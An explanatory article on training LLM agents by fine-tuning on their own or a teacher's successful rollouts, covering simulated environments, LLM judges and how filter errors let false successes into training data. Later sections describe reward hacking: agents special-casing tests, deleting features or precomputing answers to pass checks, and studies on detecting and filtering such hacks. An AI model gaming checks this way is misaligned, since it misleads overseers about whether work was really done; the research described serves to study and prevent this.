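# Training LLM agents on their own successful evaluation rollouts: rejection-sampling and supervised fine-tuning

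## Agents, rollouts and fine-tuning on successes

Fine-tuning on successful rollouts is a method for training AI agents. Developers run an agent many times on practice tasks, discard the failed runs, and train a model to reproduce what the agent wrote in the successful ones. The tasks often come from a simulated environment built to evaluate agents, so the same environment is used for both testing and training. The idea is older than language models, and by 2026 it is common practice. How much it helps depends a good deal on whose runs are used and how developers determined that those runs succeeded.

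### One run, step by step

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when a program around it lets it act as well as write. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, give an example from the payments company PayPal, where they work. A simulated customer who is only browsing asks a shopping assistant to confirm that his account holds $450 and to find white running shoes under $150. The assistant sends a request to an account service, which returns a balance of $450, and another to a commerce service, which returns three pairs of shoes at $139.99, $69.99 and $129.99. It then lists the shoes for the customer and adds that his balance would cover any of them before tax and shipping.

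Each request to a service is a tool call, a structured piece of text that the surrounding program reads and carries out. The harness is that program together with the agent's instructions and list of tools. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, here the two services, their records and the customer. A step is one output of the agent, either a tool call or a message to the user, so the shoe example has three steps. A rollout is the full record of one run, including tool results. Many papers call it a trajectory.

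The run starts from a scenario, which specifies what the customer wants in one simulated task, what is true at the start (the $450 balance, for instance) and what outcome counts as success. One scenario can yield many different rollouts because LLMs choose their words partly at random. Ten runs of the shoe task may take several routes, and some may fail.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. The environment has a state that the agent cannot observe directly. In the example, the state is PayPal's records, and the agent sees only what the account service returns. The agent's policy, written π(a | h), gives the probability of each possible next action a given the history h so far. Each training example will have the same form, pairing a history with the step that followed it.

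Most agents also write out some reasoning before they act. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the now common loop of thought, action and observation. A thought adds text to the history that the next action depends on, but it doesn't change the environment.

### What fine-tuning does

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already gone through its main training and continues on new examples, each made of an input and a target text. Every update shifts the model's weights so that the target becomes more probable given the input. For an input x and a target y of T tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is the negative log-likelihood:

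L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the sum runs over the T target tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, it adds about 0.51. In agent training, the targets are the agent's own outputs, while customer messages and tool results are part of the input.

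This formula has no term for success. Whether a task went well affects training only through the choice of which rollouts to use as targets, so the success filter, the rule that keeps or discards a rollout, is very important.

This kind of training is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of it that uses less compute and memory by freezing the original weights and training only small additional matrices.

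In own-rollout rejection-sampling fine-tuning (own-rollout RFT), a model trains on its own successful runs, which are called on-policy data. In teacher SFT, a weaker model trains on a stronger model's successful runs, which are off-policy data. Chuang and colleagues did both on the same scenarios, with the open-weight model Qwen3-30B as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5 as the main teacher.

A model's own successes contain only behaviour that the model already produces some of the time, so training on them makes that behaviour more frequent. Successes from a teacher model can include behaviour that the student would almost never produce unaided, but collecting them requires access to a better model.

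### Why a benchmark can supply training data

To fine-tune an agent, developers need examples of the work done well. People can write these by hand, but long runs with reasoning and tool calls are tedious to write, which is why Yao and colleagues turned to model-generated runs. An agent benchmark already has most of what is needed to generate such examples automatically, because it has tasks, an environment to act in, and a way to grade the result. Chuang and colleagues call this a "benchmark-as-environment" approach and trace it to tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks across simulated apps. Li and colleagues define an agentic environment as a system for both evaluating and training LLM agents.

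The verdict is the hardest of these ingredients to find elsewhere. Tau-bench and AppWorld check the final state of the database instead of comparing the run with a model answer, so two agents that issue the same refund through different sequences of tool calls both pass, and both runs can become training data. Most real work comes with no such check. *Re-ReST* (2024), a self-training method for language agents, assumes that ground-truth feedback is available during training, which is true for many agent tasks but much less reliably so for language tasks in general.

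Once developers have trained an agent on a benchmark's scenarios, a good score on them no longer shows that the agent can handle new tasks. Developers therefore set some scenarios aside and generate no training data from them. Chuang and colleagues held out 51 of their 208 scenarios and trained on rollouts from the other 157.

### Real backends and simulated ones

Li and colleagues divide environments into symbolic ones, where program code controls what happens after each action, and neural ones, where a trained model predicts what would happen. This matters when training on successful rollouts, because it determines whether success is judged from the results of running code or from a model's predictions.

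Tau-bench and AppWorld are symbolic environments, meaning that code executes the tool calls and keeps the records. Their tools act on a working database. For example, a refund tool changes a record, and the checker reads that record afterwards. Coding benchmarks check outcomes with test suites instead. SWE-bench gives the agent a real software repository with a reported bug, and a run succeeds if the repository passes a fixed set of tests after the agent's change. A symbolic environment may still have an artificial customer, as in tau-bench, where a language model plays that role.

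This takes a lot of work to build. Chuang and colleagues point out that AppWorld took 14 months, about 100,000 lines of code and some 1,800 unit tests. Their environment has no database. Instead, language models simulate the customer and the tools, keep track of what the records would contain, and judge the result. A team can set this up quickly and include tools that its engineers have not finished.

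The saving makes the verdict less certain. In the PayPal environment, there is no record of the refund the agent supposedly made, so a model has to judge success from a transcript that other models helped write. A simulated tool can also return something the real service never would. If the rollout still passes the filter, the agent's response to that invented answer becomes a training target.

Hard checks also accept some bad runs, though for a different reason. A check on the final answer misses errors that don't change that answer. Yao and colleagues ran an LLM on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and graded its answers against the known ones. They then read a random 50 of the runs with correct answers and found hallucinated reasoning or facts in three of them (6%). The share was 14% when the model reasoned without access to Wikipedia. These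 samples are small, but they show the general problem of false successes, which are rollouts that the filter accepts although the agent did not do the task properly.

### Where the method came from

Training a policy to copy recorded actions is behavioural cloning, a technique from the 1980s. Filtered behavioural cloning copies only the better recordings. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) defines it as fitting only the top few per cent of trajectories by total reward. If the reward is pass or fail, this amounts to keeping the successes. The paper expresses reservations about using the technique for long tasks, because filtering throws away failed trajectories, which often contain good stretches that reinforcement learning from recorded data can join together.

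Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to LLM reasoning in *STaR*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning on each question, kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On a commonsense question set, their 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. As with all methods of this kind, problems the model never solves contribute nothing to training, so the loop eventually stalls. To address this, they showed the model the right answer, had it write reasoning that leads there, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint.

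The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" is usually credited to *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023). In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing samples and discarding those that fail a criterion. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then discarded the wrong ones and removed near-duplicates that used the same equations in the same order. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 41.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 35.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

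Accuracy did not rise for the 33-billion-parameter version (54.6% before, 54.5% after). On the average training question, the larger model got nearly 89 of its 100 attempts right, but those 89 contained fewer than three distinct solutions, compared with more than five for the small model. A capable agent that trains on its own runs can likewise have a high pass rate but little variety in its training data.

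In the same month, *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to machine translation with two nested loops. A "Grow" step samples many translations from the current model. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the samples that score above a threshold, which rises with each step. The scores come from a learned model of translation quality, not from comparison with a correct answer. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tried several training objectives from reinforcement learning, and plain behavioural cloning outperformed them all. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the scheme to a pass/fail reward and interpreted it as expectation-maximisation, an older statistical algorithm that alternates between weighting data and refitting a model to it.

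Repeating the loop stops helping fairly soon. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* that, on mathematics problems, the first round brought the largest gain and progress stopped after the third. They attributed this to a shift in the training data, as each round's data held more solutions to easy questions and fewer to hard ones. Performance improved when they supplied a correct solution for every question the model had failed, which supports their explanation.

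All of this work concerned single answers to single questions, but training on agent runs had also begun early. Yao and colleagues took 3,000 correct runs by a prompted 540-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned models of 8 and 62 billion parameters on them. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion model did better than the 62-billion model under any prompting method they tried. This was teacher SFT, before that name was standard. *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, 2023) combined the two lines of work by running the sampling-and-training loop on a question-answering agent that takes several steps. After two rounds, the loop produced a small model that came close to the large model it started from, with about a hundredth of the parameters. The filter again used no correct answers; a language model ranked the candidate steps.

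### A standard recipe with an unsettled name

Fine-tuning agents on their own successful rollouts was an established method by 2026. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) calls it "a standard method for training LLM agents" in its first sentence and uses it as the baseline. *EvoCUA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, training on tens of thousands of the agent's own successful runs and varying the number of attempts per task with the agent's current success rate. *T²PO* (2026) uses it as a warm-up, fine-tuning the base model for one pass on its own high-scoring runs so that the agent produces well-formed actions before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as GRPO, has since drawn much of the research attention, but it does not necessarily replace fine-tuning on successes, as *T²PO*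 shows.

The recipe's name varies across these papers. Chuang and colleagues reserve "RFT" for training on the agent's own rollouts and call training on a teacher's filtered successes "SFT". *EvoCUA* also uses "RFT" for the agent's own runs, and *T²PO* calls this "rejective fine-tuning". In software engineering, however, Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains use "RFT" for training on a stronger teacher's runs, filtered with the project's tests.

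*Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents for very long tasks, also uses the term "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for training a student on a different model's successful runs. It ran the model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses and kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, about a quarter of the total if Kimi K3 made one attempt per task and harness. In mathematics, *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also uses "RFT" for training on a teacher's correct solutions.

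The term "RFT" has been ambiguous from the start. Yuan and colleagues got their best result for the 7-billion-parameter model, 49.3%, by pooling correct solutions from several models, and they called that RFT as well. "Rejection sampling" describes the filtering, whatever the source of the samples. The same initials also stand for "reinforcement fine-tuning", a different method in which a grader's scores guide the training directly.

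"RFT improved the agent by two points" means little unless the reader knows which model generated the training rollouts. In one paper the gain measures how much an agent improves by training on its own successes, and in another it measures how much a weaker model can learn from a stronger one.

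## How simulated rollouts are judged and filtered

No later training step corrects the success filter's mistakes. At PayPal, a language model judges at the end of a simulated conversation whether it succeeded, so the filter's quality also depends on the rest of the simulation.

### PayPal's environment, part by part

Each simulated rollout starts from a scenario, a file with five fields. They give the customer's goal, the facts he knows, the system facts (what PayPal's records contain at the start), the expected final state of those records, and the behaviour the team expects of the agent. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, a customer wants to add $100 to his balance. The system facts include a valid funding source, so the expected final state is a balance $100 higher. All 208 scenarios are fictional, and none prescribes a sequence of tool calls.

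A language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. It receives the goal and the customer's facts but not the system facts, and it replies to each of the agent's messages. It ends the conversation when the goal appears to be met or after ten turns. The simulator can have one of three personas. The "power" user supplies every constraint at the start, the "ambiguous" user leaves out key information, and the "confused" user may misunderstand the replies. The power user is the default because it causes the fewest failures that are not the agent's fault (3.55% of runs, against 5.14% for the confused persona and 5.50% for the ambiguous one). However, an agent trained on these rollouts will have practised mostly on unusually clear customers.

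The agent can send a request to the account service or the commerce service, or write to the customer. It writes its requests in ordinary English. Tool simulators, which are also language models, write the services' replies as structured data. They work from the request, the system facts and the current state of the records, and are instructed not to invent anything else.

The state tracker is a language model that stands in for the database. After every tool call, it reads the whole conversation and writes down what the records should now contain. A search for shoes changes nothing, while a request to add $200 to the balance changes the record only if the tool's reply reports success. The next balance enquiry should then show the new figure. Chuang and colleagues have the tracker reread the full history each time because small errors could otherwise build up from one state to the next. The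 tracker still depends on the tool simulator, so if the simulator wrongly reports that a refund went through, the tracker will record a refund.

When a rollout ends, a goal-completion judge receives the tracker's final state, the full transcript and the scenario. It returns one of three verdicts: the goal was completed, the user caused a failure, or the agent caused a failure. In a scenario like the shoe search, the final state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that did nothing would match it. The judge therefore has to use the transcript to decide. A second judge flags any facts that the simulated tools or customer made up. The success filter uses only the first judge's verdict, so a flagged rollout can stay in the training data.

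### How faithful the simulation is

When a GPT-5 model played all the simulating and judging roles, the second judge found made-up information in the tools' replies in 1.33% of runs and in the customer's in 0.67%. If the tool rate holds for the training rollouts, about 14 of the 1,078 that the team kept from its own agent contain a made-up tool reply.

Those low rates depend on a strong state tracker and a complete scenario file. When Chuang and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o only as the state tracker, tool hallucinations rose to 3.61%. When they deleted system facts from the file at random, the simulated tools hallucinated more, and when they deleted the customer's facts, the simulated customer did. Some of the labour that simulation saves therefore goes into writing the scenarios.

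The hallucination rates are also hard to verify. In 94.7% of a sample of conversations, two human experts and the judge all agreed on whether the tools had hallucinated. They disagreed on the other 5.3%, which is about four times the 1.33% hallucination rate, so this check is too coarse to confirm a rate that low.

To check the state tracker, the team sampled 50 state changes, each directly after a tool call, and had three people assess them. By majority vote, 46 of the 50 (92%) were correct, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Errors in the tracked state can affect both the tools, which read from it, and the judge, which grades it.

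Models did much worse on a harder test. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) took 400 tool calls from 167 environments that run on real code, which showed exactly what each call returned and changed. It gave seven leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the state before each call, the call and the tool's source code, and asked them to predict the reply and the new state. When a call changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 97% of the time, but when it changed something, they got it right only 10% to 23% of the time. For calls that changed exactly five fields, no model got more than 4% right.

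*EnvSimBench* is a harsher test than PayPal's. It required an exact match on the whole state, including timestamps that no model could know without running the code. It also ran the models without extended reasoning, and half of its samples changed three to six fields at once. PayPal's assessors only had to decide whether a tracked state was correct, and a balance top-up or a dispute probably changes few fields. The 92% is believable for simple records, but it would be a poor guide to an environment where one action updates an order, an inventory count and a log.

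The most worrying result in *EnvSimBench* is that, on calls with three or more changes, four of the models often wrote exactly the correct reply while getting the state wrong. These cases made up 50% to 64% of their state errors. The agent sees only the reply, so it can't detect the error, and neither can someone who checks the simulation by reading transcripts. The survey by Li and colleagues finds the same gap across the field. Methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but researchers have done much less to measure how faithful it is to the real environment.

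*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) suggests, however, that training may not require exact fidelity. In its method, Simia, a single model writes an entire rollout in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' replies, with one existing rollout as a guide. Before generation, a language model checks that the guiding examples are complete and logical. Afterwards, rules repair malformed tool calls and discard rollouts that use tools which don't exist. No step checks whether the agent in the new rollout completed its task.

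Simia also lets the simulating model invent details missing from the prompt, which PayPal forbids. In one illustration, the agent looks up an airline customer, and the simulating model makes up an email address, a date of birth and a payment card. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model learned as much from simulated rollouts as from the same number of real ones on two sets of benchmarks, and more on a third. This is likely because the agent is learning what to do with a customer record, and an invented birthday works as well as a real one for that purpose. Invented facts do harm when the agent's correct next action depends on them, such as whether an order still qualifies for a refund.

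Simia also has a reinforcement-learning version, in which OpenAI's o4-mini simulates the environment and judges whether the agent succeeded. On office tasks involving two applications, an agent trained this way scored 64.7%, against 60.8% for one trained in the real environment. The real software returned short, fixed error messages, while the simulator explained the problem, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. These explanations help the agent learn, but it will get the short messages once deployed. Simia warns that simulation may introduce a bias relative to real deployments.

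### How often PayPal's judge is right

The abstract of the PayPal paper reports over 90% agreement between humans and the judge. The appendix gives 82.7% for goal completion, the verdict that decides which rollouts become training data. Agreement is 94.7% on each of the two hallucination labels, and the average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure.

The stated sample is 50 conversations, but no whole number out of 50 gives 82.7%. A sample of 75 could give both 82.7% (62 of 75) and 94.7% (71 of 75), so the sample was probably larger than stated.

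The 82.7% is the share of conversations in which the two experts and the judge all gave the same label. The judge agreed with each expert at least that often, and possibly more, since some of the remaining 17.3% may be cases where the experts disagreed with each other. The figure doesn't show whether the judge errs more by rejecting good rollouts or by letting failures into the training set, which is the important question for training data. In the worst case, where every disagreement is a rollout that the judge passed and the experts would have failed, about 270 of the agent's 1,570 rollouts would be false successes. That would be a quarter of the rollouts the team kept, though the real share is probably well below that.

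Changing the judge also changed the scores. In one experiment, Chuang and colleagues used GPT-5 for the simulation and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The untrained agent's completion rate fell from 65.6% to 53.8%, and GPT-5's rate as an agent fell from 85.8% to 75.8%. When Gemini did both the simulating and the judging, the untrained agent's rate was 64.6%. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the choice of judge matters little for comparing agents, but it could change whether more than a tenth of all rollouts pass the filter.

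The team ran each of the 157 training scenarios ten times with each model, for 1,570 rollouts per model. The judge passed 1,078 (69%) of the rollouts by the agent, Qwen3-30B, and 1,209 (77%) of those by the teacher, GPT-5. The gap was wider on the held-out scenarios, where the agent passed 66% of the time and the teacher 86%. Chuang and colleagues do not explain why the teacher did so much worse on the training scenarios.

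### Unit tests and self-critique

In software engineering, unit tests determine whether a rollout succeeded. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,438 real bug reports and feature requests from 11 Python projects. Each comes with the code as it stood at the time and the project's own tests. To check that the tests separated solutions from failures, they ran them on the code before and after the human developer's fix, and kept a task only if more tests passed after the fix. The setup took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time.

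*SWE-Gym* shows how little training data a weak agent produces. A 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's successes tried every task six times and passed on 868 attempts, about 6%.

*Marathoner* automated the building of such tasks. It took 100,000 large code changes from 10,000 repositories and used the tests that came with each change to check the new feature, and the older tests to check that nothing else had broken. The harness made little difference to how much data survived. The teacher, Kimi K3, passed 14,159 times in Claude Code, 13,583 times in Codex and 13,078 times in OpenClaw.

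Requiring a passing rollout also removed the broken tasks that an automated pipeline is bound to produce, without anyone having to find them. If the teacher solved a task, its instructions and tests were at least consistent enough to be satisfied. The filter removed tasks that were too hard for the teacher as well.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate realistic websites, once. They wanted to find out whether an agent could improve without any correct answers, so they used no tests or judge and removed only runs that showed signs of failure. They dropped a run if the agent wrote that the task was "impossible" or that it "cannot" continue, if its final answer was empty, was "N/A" or began with "No", if the website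 returned an error, or if the program couldn't parse the agent's output.

The filter kept 58 of the 812 rollouts. Patel and colleagues then checked these against the benchmark's answers and found that 25 (43%) were correct. About 58 of the original 812 were correct, so the filter also discarded about 33 correct ones. Some of these losses were unavoidable because the filter discards every run that ends in "N/A", which is the right answer to a number of WebArena tasks. The training data therefore contains no examples of correctly reporting that a task can't be done.

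| Source | Agent that produced the rollouts | What decides success | Attempted | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B (own rollouts) | LLM judge | 1,570 | 1,078 | 69% |
| Chuang and colleagues | GPT-5 (teacher) | LLM judge | 1,570 | 1,209 | 77% |
| *Marathoner* | Kimi K3 (teacher) | Unit tests | 159,000 if one attempt per task and harness | 40,820 | 26% |
| Pan and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (own rollouts) | Unit tests | 14,628 | 868 | 6% |
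| Patel and colleagues | Qwen1.5-72B (own rollouts) | Signs of failure in the run | 812 | 58 | 7% |

The share of rollouts kept is nearly the same in the last two rows, but the 868 in the *SWE-Gym* row passed a project's tests, while more than half of the 58 from WebArena were failures. A filter with a low pass rate can therefore still let through many failures.

### False successes when the agent rarely succeeds

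WebArena's filter accepted only 33 of about 754 failed runs (4.4%), but failures outnumbered successes thirteen to one, so even this low rate let through many failures relative to the number of successes.

Let p be the share of rollouts that really succeed, t the share of those successes that the filter passes, and f the share of failures that it passes. The share of the kept data that is clean is then:

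clean share = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a judge passes 95% of real successes and 10% of failures. These rates are illustrative, since Chuang and colleagues don't report them for their judge. An agent like PayPal's, which succeeds about 65% of the time, would produce about 650 successes and 350 failures in 1,000 rollouts. The judge would pass about 618 of the successes and 35 of the failures, so about 95% of the rollouts kept for training would be real successes.

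If the agent succeeds 7% of the time, as the WebArena agent did, 1,000 rollouts contain 70 successes and 930 failures. A judge with the same error rates passes about 67 of the successes and 93 of the failures, so only 42% of the training data consists of real successes.

Patel and colleagues got almost the same result with their crude rules. Their filter passed far fewer successes than the imaginary judge (43% against 95%), but it also passed fewer failures (4.4% against 10%). Both were nearly ten times as likely to pass a success as a failure, and for a given success rate this ratio alone determines how clean the data is. To get 95% clean data from an agent that succeeds 7% of the time, a judge that passes 95% of successes could pass no more than about four of every thousand failures.

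Own-rollout RFT is therefore most exposed to false successes when a weak agent attempts hard tasks, which is also where it might seem most useful. Teacher SFT has an advantage here even apart from the quality of the teacher's behaviour, because a teacher that succeeds more often leaves fewer failures for the judge to mistake for successes. Noisy data can still be useful. Patel and colleagues' agent improved after training on its 58 rollouts, perhaps because a run that fails at the last step still contains many sensible clicks.

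The same calculation applies to each scenario. If a scenario is broken or impossible for the agent, and the judge passes one failure in ten, then ten attempts will produce at least one false success 65% of the time. Every rollout that the filter keeps from that scenario will be wrong. There can be many such scenarios even when the average success rate is 65%. PayPal's untrained agent completed 75% of the conversations with one or two turns but only 43% of those with five or more. With the hypothetical judge's error rates, 97% of the short conversations kept would be real successes, compared with 88% of the long ones.

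### Too many easy tasks

Even a perfect filter distorts the mix of tasks in the training data. If an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task that it completes 90% of the time and ten at a hard one that it completes 10% of the time, about nine rollouts of the easy task and one of the hard task pass the filter. The agent then trains mostly on what it can already do. Ding and colleagues saw this effect grow from round to round on mathematics problems.

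*Marathoner*'s filter is most likely to remove the hardest tasks, which the team built to teach endurance. Each one chains together five ordinary tasks, and a rollout passes only if the agent solves all five. Kimi K3's overall pass rate was about 26%. If it solved each part at that rate, independently of the others, it would complete about one chain in 900. Three attempts at each of the 3,000 chained tasks would then yield about ten successful rollouts among the 40,820. The real number may well be higher, because a chain of five easy tasks is more likely to succeed than this assumes.

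Pan and colleagues countered the bias toward easy tasks by capping the number of rollouts per task. Their agent, in a harness with a fixed workflow, attempted each of 230 simpler tasks 30 times per round. With more attempts, the agent solved more tasks, which added variety, but it also produced many more rollouts of tasks that it solved almost every time. The cap kept at most two successes per task and preferred those with the fewest interaction rounds. Training on the capped data was faster and produced a slightly better agent than training on the full set. A cap of about one would leave too little data. When they removed all repeats from a different set of 491 teacher rollouts, 294 remained, and the model trained on those did worse than the one trained on all 491.

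PayPal's team did not mention a cap on successful rollouts per scenario. Its agent averaged about seven successes in ten attempts at each training scenario, so a cap of two would have reduced 1,078 rollouts to at most 314. With only 157 scenarios, that may be too large a cut.

When the filter makes mistakes, a cap can also lower the share of real successes among the kept rollouts. Suppose the agent makes ten attempts at each of the easy and hard tasks above, and the judge passes 95% of successes and 10% of failures. Without a cap, about 90% of the kept rollouts are real successes. With a cap of two per task, the share falls to about 79%, because the cap mostly removes real successes on the easy task and leaves the hard task's rollouts, about half of which are false successes. *SWE-Gym*'s tests presumably pass few failures, so a cap does little harm there. With an LLM judge, a cap would be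 safer after a second check on the rollouts of hard scenarios.

### Runs that succeed by luck

An outcome filter keeps rollouts that reach the right result by a bad method, such as the hallucinated reasoning that Yao and colleagues found behind some correct answers. Training on these rollouts teaches the model the bad method too. How much the filter reduces a bad habit depends on how often that habit leads to failure in the scenarios.

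Suppose a refund agent skips the eligibility check half the time, and one in ten customers is ineligible. In 100 runs, the agent checks 50 times and always does the right thing. In the other 50 runs it refunds without checking, and 45 of those customers are eligible. The filter keeps 95 runs, and in 45 of them (47%) the agent skipped the check. Training on these successes barely changes the habit. Adding more scenarios with ineligible customers would help, but just running more rollouts wouldn't, because the proportion would stay the same.

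Another remedy is PayPal's scenario format, which includes a field describing the behaviour the team expects of the agent. If this field requires an eligibility check, the judge can fail a run that skipped the check even when the final state is correct. This works only for behaviour that the scenario's author anticipated.

### Runs that cheat

An agent can pass a check by luck, but it can also learn to pass the check without doing the task, which reinforcement learning researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might write a special case for the exact input that a test uses and leave the bug in place. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines a hacked response as one that earns the reward while a loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. If the loophole is a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, researchers can test for hacking by replacing it with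 a wrong hint and seeing whether the model's answer becomes wrong too.

Stricter checks remove many hacks but not all. In GSO, a benchmark that measures how much agents speed up software, some models deleted features or stored answers in advance to make a program look faster. The benchmark's demanding speed threshold filters out many of these hacks, but according to *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them*, 1% to 5% of solutions are still hacks under the default threshold.

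Finding the remaining false successes among rollouts that one judge has accepted takes new information, such as a human reading a sample, a hidden test or a check against the real backend, rather than more analysis of the same records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this for reinforcement learning in which an automatic verifier supplies the reward. Without other information about which responses are correct, even the complete training record, with every prompt, response and verdict and the model's internal updates, gives no advantage in detecting hacks. Different accounts of which responses are truly correct fit that record equally well, and the same reasoning applies to the accepted rollouts.

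When researchers do have that information, removing hacks from the fine-tuning data helps. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a test environment with both an exploitable check and a true one. Removing the hacks kept later hacking below 20% and preserved the model's real performance. The true check is needed only once, on a fixed dataset, so this approach requires fewer resources than monitoring an entire reinforcement-learning run.

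*Steering RL Training* compared several ways of flagging hacks during reinforcement learning and either penalising the flagged samples or excluding them from training. With perfect flags, the model hacked little and coded at least as well as one trained in an environment without loopholes. Less accurate flags still reduced hacking, but they made the model worse at coding.

### Cheating that survives a perfect filter

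Removing every hack may not be enough if the model's reasoning stays in the training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on short coding problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong, so passing them all required writing a special case for the wrong one.

To collect the training data, they added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, which it did 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, picked out honest ones and discarded any remaining hacks. The final set had 146 examples. An LLM judge labelled the answers, and Azarbal checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three special-cased answers that the judge had missed.

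One copy of the model, trained on these examples with the original instruction still in the prompt, hacked less than before. Another copy was trained on the same answers with the instruction removed from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more than the untrained model, although every answer in its training data was honest.

They favour an explanation based on the reasoning that preceded those honest answers. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one test was wrong. Sometimes it considered a workaround and then wrote the correct function anyway. On this explanation, training with the instruction removed taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and on new problems that thinking sometimes led to a hack.

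A model can also pass on traits to a copy of itself through data that looks unrelated to them. To see whether that was the cause, the team trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. Every model ended up hacking more than it did after training with the instruction left in, so the visible reasoning seems to account for at least part of the effect.

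The evidence is limited to 146 examples from one kind of coding problem, plus a multiple-choice version in which the same thing happened. Training on the answers without the reasoning would be a decisive test. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with commenters that this experiment would be valuable but had not run it. They also doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

Ordinary own-rollout RFT uses the same prompt for collecting data and for training, and in this experiment that combination reduced hacking. But some pipelines change the prompt between the two stages. Simia's last processing step rewrites the system prompts to match the environment where the agent will work. A team that collects data with a forceful prompt to get more successes, then trains with the plain production prompt, makes the same kind of switch as in the experiment.

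The switch can also work in the other direction. In later work on recontextualization, Azarbal and colleagues collected responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trained on them with prompts that are more tolerant of it. They wanted the model to behave well even when its instructions leave room to cheat.

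## Turning a rollout into step-level training pairs

To make training examples, Chuang and colleagues cut each accepted rollout at every point where the agent produced a tool call or a message to the customer. For step s, the input xₛ is the whole history before that step, and the target yₛ is what the agent wrote next. Their paper doesn't print a loss, but the usual one applies the token-by-token fine-tuning loss to each pair and adds up the results:

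L(θ) = − Σₛ log π_θ(yₛ | xₛ)

The sum runs over every step of every accepted rollout.

### The shoe example as three pairs

The agent takes three steps to answer the customer who asks about his $450 balance and white running shoes under $150, so the rollout yields three pairs. The agent's instructions and list of tools come before each history.

| Pair | Input: the history before the step | Target: what the agent wrote |
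|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's message | A request to the account service for the exact balance and currency |
| 2 | The same, plus the account request and the reply of $450.00 | A request to the commerce service for men's white running shoes under $150 |
| 3 | The same, plus the commerce request and the three pairs of shoes it returned | A message listing the balance and the three pairs, with a note that the balance would cover any of them |

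In PayPal's harness, the model sends a message by making a call with the message text as its argument. It therefore learns when to stop gathering information the same way it learns which service to call.

The judge passed the rollout as a whole, so training treats every phrase in it as correct, including incidental details. The commerce request asks for links and current promotions, which the customer hadn't mentioned, so training makes the model a little more likely to add such extras. The final message tells the customer that the listings gave no merchant names or direct links, a good habit that training also reinforces.

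The order of the two requests is also partly arbitrary. The shoe search doesn't depend on the balance, so the agent could have searched first. Training on this rollout makes the model more likely to check the balance first, but another successful rollout of the same scenario might search first. With several varied successes per scenario, the model learns that both orders work.

### Pair counts and training settings

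PayPal's own agent produced 1,078 accepted rollouts, which gave 5,017 pairs, or 4.7 per rollout. The teacher, GPT-5, produced 1,209 accepted rollouts, which gave 8,057 pairs, or 6.7 per rollout. The teacher therefore supplied 12% more rollouts but 61% more pairs. Chuang and colleagues don't explain why its runs were longer. GPT-5 may make more requests per customer message, or it may succeed more often in long conversations. The two training sets therefore differ in size as well as in which model wrote them.

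Both sets were used to train the same base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. A small component called the router picks which blocks of weights, called "experts", handle each token.

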